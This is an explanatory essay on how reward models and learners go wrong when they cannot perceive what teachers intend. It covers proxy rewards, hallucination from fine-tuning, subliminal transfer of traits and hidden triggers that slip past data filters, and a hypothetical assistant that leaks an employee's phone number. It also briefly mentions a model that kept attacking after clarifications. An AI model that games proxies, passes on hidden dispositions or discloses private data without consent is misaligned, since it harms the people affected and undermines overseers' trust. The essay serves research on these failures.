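*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a reward model lacks features that matter. A simulated robot had to feed a person with a spoon. The true reward depended on factors including how close the spoon was to the mouth and whether the food ended up there or on the floor. The researchers used the true reward to generate preferences between pairs of attempts, trained a small neural network on those preferences as a reward model, and then trained the robot to maximize the network's output.

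| Reward used to train the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Learned, with all relevant features visible | 97.3% |
| Learned, with the food hidden | 4.0% |
| True reward, with the food hidden from the robot | 99.0% |

The last row shows that the robot could learn to feed someone without seeing the food, as long as the reward was correct. The problem was in the reward model, which lacked the information it needed to interpret the preferences.

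With the food hidden, the reward model gave too much weight to part of the distance between spoon and mouth. It also gave weight to a joint angle and two parts of the robot's movement that didn't affect the reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food. This is the kind of substitution the calculation predicts, but the evidence isn't perfectly clean, since the reward model with all the features also overweighted the distance. Tien and colleagues also don't report that hiding the food made the model penalize something good, as the weight of −0.6 does.

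Another of their tasks shows that a distinction can cause similar trouble when it is present in the reward model's input but hard to extract. A robot had to scratch an itch, and the reward model received the positions and forces needed to work out whether it had. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the model predicted 92.8% of held-out preferences correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time. Overseers who relied on the model's accuracy would have had no warning of this failure. The robot performed much better when the researchers added a feature that directly indicated whether it had scratched the itch.

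### Confident guessing

Research on facts provides a third source of evidence about what happens when lessons go beyond what a model can represent. Developers had long suspected that training a language model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model of the time.

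They first checked which facts the model already knew. For each question, such as where a certain town is located, they used ten prompts with different examples and collected 17 answers per prompt. If none was right, they classified the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best moment, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation:

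accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned 90% of the known facts and 10% of the unknown ones should score 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05, or about 39.8%. Once it has learned everything, it should score about 36.4%.

The damage was greater when every training fact was unknown. After 50 passes, the model answered 55.8% of the questions whose answers it had reliably known before, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

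#### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation for what a model says when it doesn't know the answer. A model that can't work out the right answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions are usually like. Its best guess is the single distribution P that minimizes the total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. In ordinary supervised training, P is the average of their answers, which is the lighthouse formula with all unfamiliar questions treated as one situation.

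They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards the same split. When the training answers were spread evenly over all four letters, the model's guesses were spread evenly too.

With open questions, the average is spread over many possible answers. A model that picks one still writes a definite sentence, so the reader can't tell it is a guess. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of these labels on questions chosen regardless of familiarity, the model gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

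Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model increasingly guessed when declining to answer also lost 3 points, and increasingly declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

The final experiment trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. The reward model generally gave unfamiliar answers high scores if all the unfamiliar examples in its training had correct answers, and low scores if those examples all had wrong answers. A reward model can therefore give high scores to answers it cannot judge.

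#### How new facts damage old ones

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed small transformers as they learned invented biographies. The models first learned how common each birthplace, employer and other detail was overall. Their performance then stayed flat, with predictions that matched the average over everyone, for a period roughly proportional to the number of people. After that, they began to learn facts about individuals, and immediately became overconfident about people they had never encountered.

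In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, the models lost much of what they had known and learned little about the new people. The attention patterns that retrieve facts stayed stable, and a tiny network without attention showed the same behaviour. The researchers therefore think that new facts corrupt the stored associations themselves. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reduced made-up answers by adding a few known facts late in training.

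Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, asked why models become less accurate on facts they already know when they are trained on new ones. Models might learn a general habit of answering without knowledge, run out of capacity, or store new facts in a way that interferes with similar old ones. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B that 10,000 invented places were in certain countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Before training, the researchers measured how similar the model's representations of these names were to its representations of real cities. They also measured how far its accuracy on known facts later fell from its peak.

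| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed names, two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed names, one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Mixed names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points for mixed names and at most 4 for random codes. The model learned the new facts completely in both cases, so interference explains this difference better than a general habit of guessing or a lack of capacity. The model represents the names Bergadena and Milan similarly, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

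The damage was largely avoidable. In the main experiment, which used real facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points. Penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier version of itself cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

These findings don't refute the blind guess, because Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly, while Kang and colleagues looked mainly at questions it had never been able to answer.

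### From missing facts to missing distinctions

A model can memorize a missing fact and use it whenever the same question comes up, but it has to judge consent separately in each thread. If the phone assistant memorizes that it should give out Maria's number, that doesn't help it decide whether to give out the next employee's.

The assistant is certain to average only when it receives exactly the same input in cases with and without consent. The proof then applies to values as much as to corridors. But real email threads almost always differ in some way, and a large model can use names and phrases to memorize the right reply to each one. It may then reproduce every training label without averaging. Experiments like Kang and colleagues' suggest that it will fall back on an average reply in new threads, but those experiments involved facts rather than values.

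Their reward-model test is the closest of these experiments to training on values. It showed that a reward model that can't judge an answer gives it the score typical of such answers in training. If most of the hard-to-judge threads in the overseers' data involved consent, a reward model for the phone assistant might favour disclosure whenever it couldn't tell. This is an inference, because the test concerned factual correctness and the researchers deliberately made the typical score extreme.

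Values may also be harder to learn than when to say "I don't know". A model could learn the latter because it can often detect that a question is unfamiliar, but a thread may look ordinary to a model that can't represent the relevant distinction. If the overseers labelled some threads "check with the employee first" for reasons the assistant couldn't detect, it would probably ask about equally often whether or not it needed to. Kang and colleagues saw this pattern when they placed "I don't know" labels without regard to familiarity.

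Slow learning might serve as a warning, as in trial training, but the assistant would quickly learn an easy stand-in, such as an apology, and that would hide the problem. Stopping training early protected Gekhman and colleagues' model, but it wouldn't help here because the assistant would pick up the apology first.

Interference may well affect values too. Kaplan and colleagues found it in ordinary instruction training, where accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak. Lessons about phone numbers could similarly disturb how the assistant treats medical records if it represents the two kinds of request alike. No experiment described here measured that. Some spillover might be welcome if the same rule applies to both kinds of request.

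The evidence for substitution is the most direct, because the feeding robot's reward model was learning what people supposedly wanted. But the model was a small network in a simulation, and a program supplied the preferences. A large language model has many more possible stand-ins, so it is harder to guess which one the model would learn.

The overseers could test this by training two copies of the assistant, one on the intact threads and one on threads with every trace of consent deleted but the correct labels kept. If the second copy gives similar odds of disclosure in all new threads, close to the share of training threads with consent, it has learned the average. If changing a name or the tone of a message reverses its answer, it is using that detail as a stand-in for consent. If it is confident in each thread but its answers follow no pattern, it has probably memorized the training threads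 and is guessing on new ones.

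## When the teacher misjudges what the learner perceives

Suppose the phone assistant gives out Maria's number after she has refused. Its overseers might conclude that it gives privacy too little weight, when it actually failed to detect her refusal. Penalizing it would then push it towards an average reply or a visible stand-in for consent, because it has nothing better to learn from. Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and assume the assistant can't detect something it can.

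### Mistaking blindness for bad values

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) study the first mistake with the roles reversed, so that a machine watches a person and tries to infer what the person wants. In their example, someone stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is. An observer who assumes that the person understands bike lanes might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

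Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption. The observer sees a path ζ, made up of states s_t and actions a_t, and judges each candidate reward R by

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(R) · ∏ π(a_t | s_t; R, T).

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and ∏ multiplies the terms for every step of the path. T stands for the true rules by which actions change the world, and π is the policy of someone who knows those rules and pursues R nearly optimally. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the rules as the person understands them, and infer the two unknowns together:

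P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(R, T̃) · ∏ π(a_t | s_t; R, T̃).

The two observers were compared in simulated mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The mazes contain blocks that look solid but have some squares, called notches, that people can walk through. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but doesn't know about notches. She reaches the pink goal in one maze, where the way is open, and goes to the yellow one in the other two, where the only way to pink is through a notch.

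A simplified version of this case, with invented numbers, shows why the two observers disagree. Suppose a walker heads for her favourite goal 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. When she thinks she can reach only one, she always heads for that one. The table gives the probability that she chooses pink, then yellow, then yellow again.

| Favourite goal | Knows about notches | Doesn't know |
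|---|---|---|
| Pink | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

An observer who considers only the middle column is 95% sure that she prefers yellow, but one who starts with equal odds on all four cells is 91% sure that she prefers pink.

The simulations showed the same pattern. In the hardest case, the observer that inferred only rewards was confident but wrong, while the joint observer was right. When the walker knew about notches, both observers did about equally well.

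Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse a learner can do on the true task if it ignores the person's misunderstanding:

performance gap ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where γ is the discount factor, |R|max is the largest possible reward, and the last factor measures how far the believed rules depart from the true ones. The bound grows quickly with γ, but it tells us little about mistakes as large as a hidden shortcut. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, taking a passage for a wall gives a bound of 180, although no two policies' scores can differ by more than 20.

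The team then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and preferred pink. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint observer's and at 0.76 with the other observer's, though each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches, so the study shows that people can allow for someone else's ignorance when prompted, but not how often they do so unprompted.

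Rane and colleagues tested only judgements about a walker, so applying their findings to overseers who judge a model is an inference. The logic carries over, because the assistant's disclosure could reflect either indifference to Maria's wishes or failure to register them. Overseers may be even more likely to make the mistake, since they know less about what a language model perceives than about what a pedestrian perceives.

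Joint inference also needs the right evidence. In the invented example, nearly all the useful evidence came from the maze with an open path to both goals. If every maze had hidden the pink goal behind a notch and the walker had always gone to yellow, the joint observer would have assigned a 65% probability to her preferring yellow, whichever she preferred. For the phone assistant, the equivalent of the open maze is a thread that states Maria's refusal in the plainest words. If the assistant still gives out her number, a failure to perceive the refusal becomes a poor explanation. Mythos 5, for example, kept attacking in the replays even after sixteen clarifications about its target. If the assistant stops, it may have missed subtler refusals before, though the blunt wording also draws attention to consent.

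### Assuming the learner cannot detect something it can

Overseers often try to keep a trait out of a model by removing every mention of it from the training data, but research on subliminal learning shows that this can fail. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A prompt tells one language model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything else. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these lists, a second model, the student, may name the cat as its favourite animal.

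Prompting the teacher to love cats slightly changes which numbers it writes, though a person reading the lists would find nothing to remove. A student that learns to match those numbers may change in ways that also affect its answers about animals, even if it doesn't recognize a love of cats in them.

Animals are a harmless example, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and hidden triggers can spread in the same way. One student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated text from a teacher with that skill.

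#### When it happens

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered subliminal learning in 2025, found no transfer between models with different initial weights, and offered a theory in which shared initial weights explain the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initial weights are required, because without them the two models don't connect a preference to the same shifts in the numbers.

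Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained students on number lists under many settings and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no preference. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the table shows how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

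| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared weights therefore make the effect much stronger, but they aren't necessary for it. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models of different sizes and architectures. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary training may produce less transfer.

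In some models, most of the signal was in how often each number came up first in the teacher's answers. The researchers used only those frequencies to draw new lists at random. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family.

The training method matters too. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additions to them. A setting called the rank controls how complex those additions can be. Nief and colleagues found the effect at intermediate ranks but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it had trained with, and 12.9% of the time under an empty one. (The untrained model mentioned them 8.9% of the time.)

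*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026) reports that the effect occurs at any rank, and also when all the weights are trained, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues also obtained it by training all the weights. A failed attempt to produce the effect may therefore only mean that the settings were wrong.

#### Through scores alone

A student can also pick up a teacher's preference through reinforcement learning, even though it trains on its own outputs and never reads the teacher's. In Kim and Choi (2026), *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, a student wrote lists of made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge model that preferred a certain animal scored them. The student's own preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

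The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on the researchers' scale, which is within the range they found, changes the relative odds of two animals by about 7%. The students had fewer than two billion parameters, and the researchers detected no transfer from judges in a different model family. But they report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed on these dispositions, which matters more than animal preferences to overseers who use one model to score another.

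#### Checking what the data contain

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, developed a way to look for such traits before training. In theory, no system prompt predicts the teacher's lists better than the one that produced them, because a model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match those of the source. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt in three steps:

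1. Keep the model's weights fixed and train a soft prompt, a block of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt's embeddings, to predict the data.
2. Ask the model to put this prompt into words.
3. Build up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data when used as a real prompt.

SALVE identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs using number lists from a seven-billion-parameter model, while seven other methods for optimizing prompts never did.

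SALVE also recovered the animal from training data that had hardly changed the students. Two Llama models barely picked up the preference under the usual training, but they learned it when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the embeddings. The data had contained the information even though ordinary fine-tuning had failed to transfer it.

SALVE has limits as a safety check. The prompts it recovers can include invented details, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues also tested it on data they had built to carry a trait, so it is less clear how well it works on ordinary data.

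If another model writes the phone assistant's training replies and tends to favour managers, the assistant may still learn that preference even if developers delete every thread that mentions a manager. Nobody has tested that case, and most of the evidence comes from small models and simple preferences. Having a model from a different family write the replies would probably weaken the effect, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that some of it would sometimes remain.

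### Which mistakes hurt most

A teacher can be wrong about what the learner already believes, how fast it learns or which features it uses. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares these errors for a teacher who picks a small set of labelled examples in advance and gets no feedback.

Their learner considers a finite list of rules, one of which is right, and gives each a score. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. The teacher wants the learner's expected error to be at most ε.

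Mistakes about the learner's initial beliefs do limited damage. If the teacher's estimate of every initial score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, the learner's error is at most

ε · (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

Estimates that are off by up to 20% therefore raise the limit by half, since 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5.

Mistakes about the learning rate are much more dangerous. Suppose the teacher thinks η is 0.5 and wants to cut a wrong rule's score to a thousandth of its original value. Ten contradicting examples should be enough, because 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. If η is really 0.2, ten examples only cut the score to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of its original value, and the teacher needed 31. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any size of error in the teacher's estimate of η, there are tasks in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time. A teacher who underestimates η uses more examples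 than necessary.

For features, they assume that the teacher places each example within a distance δ₁ of where the learner places it, and misjudges each rule's error rate by at most δ₂. They also assume that small shifts change few of the rules' answers, that η is below 1, and that some rule looks perfect to the teacher. The learner's error is then at most

(ε · Q_max + δ₂) / (Q* · (1 − η)^(λδ₁)),

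where Q_max is the highest initial score, Q* is the right rule's initial score, and λ measures how sensitive the rules are to shifts.

This guarantee can be weak. In the task used to test the theory, which had 160 pictures of moths and butterflies and 67 equally likely rules, it allows a learner error of about 67% if the teacher misjudges error rates by just one percentage point. Teaching worked much better than this in the simulations. Moderate noise in the features did little harm, but errors in the learning rate did a lot.

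The theorem covers cases where the teacher has a slightly distorted picture of what the learner sees and the learner can still express the right rule. It doesn't apply if the phone assistant can't represent consent at all, so a missing feature can still be harmful.

Most of the damage from a wrong learning rate came from stopping at the wrong time. Devidze and colleagues suggest using the learner's measured progress to decide when to stop, which requires some kind of feedback.

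### Keeping several hypotheses about the learner

*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot designed to give feedback during the lesson. A person teaches it to sort objects into bins. Each time the person picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go, and turns its head faster when it is more confident.

The robot assumes that the person chooses action a in state s with probability

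p(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_θ(s, a)),

where θ is a candidate set of reward weights, Q_θ is how good the action is under those weights, and β is how reliably the person picks good actions. After each demonstration, it multiplies its belief in every θ by this probability.

An ideal teacher in this model doesn't know the robot's initial beliefs or features, so it keeps a list of possible robots. After each glance by the robot, the teacher raises the probability of the possible robots that would have looked there, then works out what each would learn from the demonstration. It then chooses the next example that should help most on average across the list.

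In the simulations of a missing feature, the objects had three features. The teacher considered a robot that could perceive all three and three robots that each lacked one, and initially thought the complete robot ten times as likely as each of the others. Suppose that, for certain objects, a robot that can't perceive shape would look at the nearest bin 90% of the time, and the other three robots would do so 30% of the time. (These percentages are invented.) After three such glances, the weights are 10 × 0.3³ = 0.27 for the complete robot, 0.9³ = 0.73 for the one that lacks shape, and 0.03 for each of the others. The teacher is now 69% sure that the robot can't perceive shape. If the teacher is able to add a feature, it could then use the greedy rule to choose which one.

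Simulated teachers of this kind quickly identified the right robot on their list and estimated its performance almost perfectly. But the feedback improved what the robot learned only when the problem was its initial beliefs, not a missing feature.

Huang and colleagues also tested the feedback on 87 people who taught a virtual robot online. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest bin, and objects further out belonged in the bin with the same shape. When the robot couldn't perceive shape, feedback gave people a more accurate idea of how badly the robot was doing on the outer objects. Feedback also led them to give more examples, and the robot ended up performing worse than it did without feedback. People apparently kept trying to teach the shape rule, which the robot couldn't learn, before they gave up.

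Another 17 people taught a real robot, and only nine realized that its gaze showed what it expected. In both studies, everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

The phone assistant's overseers could do something similar by recording its prediction for each thread before they reveal the label. They might list three hypotheses, that the assistant tracks consent, apologies or who is asking, and choose threads on which each would lead to a different answer. Huang and colleagues point out that their ideal teacher works only if the true learner is on the list. If the assistant relies on message length instead, the overseers will become increasingly confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

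### When no reward fits the corrections

The learner can also detect when its candidate rewards leave something out. A robot usually infers which of its candidates is correct without checking whether any of them is. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot also estimates how well its best candidate explains the person's behavior. If even that candidate explains it poorly, the robot learns less from the behavior.

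The number β in Huang and colleagues' formula can serve as this estimate. Suppose a robot arm carrying a cup has only two candidate rewards, one for keeping the cup high and one for keeping it low. Its owner wants the arm to stay away from a laptop, which isn't among its features, and keeps pushing it sideways. Each push also raises the arm slightly. The candidate rewards give the three possible pushes these invented values:

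| Push | "Keep it high" | "Keep it low" |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −1 |
| Down | −1 | 1 |
| Sideways | 0.2 | −0.2 |

A robot that assumes β = 2 gives a sideways push a probability of 17% under "keep it high" and 8% under "keep it low". After five sideways pushes, it is 97% sure that its owner wants the cup high, which is wrong. If its owner wanted that, most of the pushes should have been upwards.

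If the robot estimates β as well, the best fit is about 0.2, so it treats the pushes as almost random. At that value, five pushes make it only 57% sure of "keep it high". The low β is a warning that the robot may lack a feature.

This caution makes the robot learn more slowly from people who are merely clumsy, because careless corrections lower β too. A low β also doesn't identify the missing feature. The method can't detect a stand-in for that feature, such as an apology, if it fits every correction so far.

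### Teachers that act only on what the student can see

When the teacher is itself a trained policy, developers can prevent it from using information that the student lacks. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) does this in simulated robots and games. It restricts the teacher to the information the two share, whereas ordinary imitation and representation distillation change the student to fit the teacher.

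RAIL trains two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's and the student's views into lists of numbers of the same length. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The teacher acts, and the system records both views of every situation.
2. The encoders learn to give two views of the same situation nearly identical numbers, and views of different situations different numbers. A further term discourages changes that would disrupt the current policy.
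3. The encoders stay fixed while reinforcement learning improves a policy that receives only the teacher's encoded view.

After training, the student runs the same policy on its own encoded view. A fact that only the teacher observes doesn't help match the two views, so training the encoders to match them does little to preserve it. If reinforcement learning could change the encoders, it would put such facts back into the encoding because they help the teacher earn rewards.

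In a task called Corners, the student has to reach one of four corners, but only the teacher knows which. In TunnelVision, the student has to turn around to see obstacles that the teacher sees at once. In CollectHealth, the student has to find boxes using camera images, while the teacher knows where they are. The table gives the student's success rates.

| Training | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
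|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a fully informed teacher | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Penalizing the teacher for actions the student can't match | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

When reinforcement learning could change the encoders, success in Corners fell to 0.28. Mammadov and colleagues also trained probes on the teacher's encoded view in that task. The probes identified the agent's own position perfectly, but identified the target corner only 25.4% of the time, where chance is 25%. RAIL had apparently removed the teacher's private information about the target while keeping the position information it shared with the learner.

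The last row of the table shows that a student could learn the two simpler tasks without a teacher, so on those tasks RAIL's advantage is only over other ways of copying a teacher. RAIL was more useful when the student worked from images. In a running task where the student saw half of each image, RAIL scored higher than reinforcement learning directly from images and trained in about four hours, compared with seven.

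RAIL needs matched recordings of both views, and Mammadov and colleagues don't guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher learns. The student must also see enough to do the task. In Corners it can try each corner in turn, but it couldn't do that if its first guess were final.

For the phone assistant, the same principle would mean writing demonstrations from the email thread alone, without opening the private consent records. A demonstrator who couldn't tell whether Maria had agreed would have to ask her, so the assistant would finally get examples of asking. But some requests would take longer than with a demonstrator who already knew the answer. RAIL has not been tried on language models, and a human demonstrator who reads the same thread may still notice things the assistant can't.
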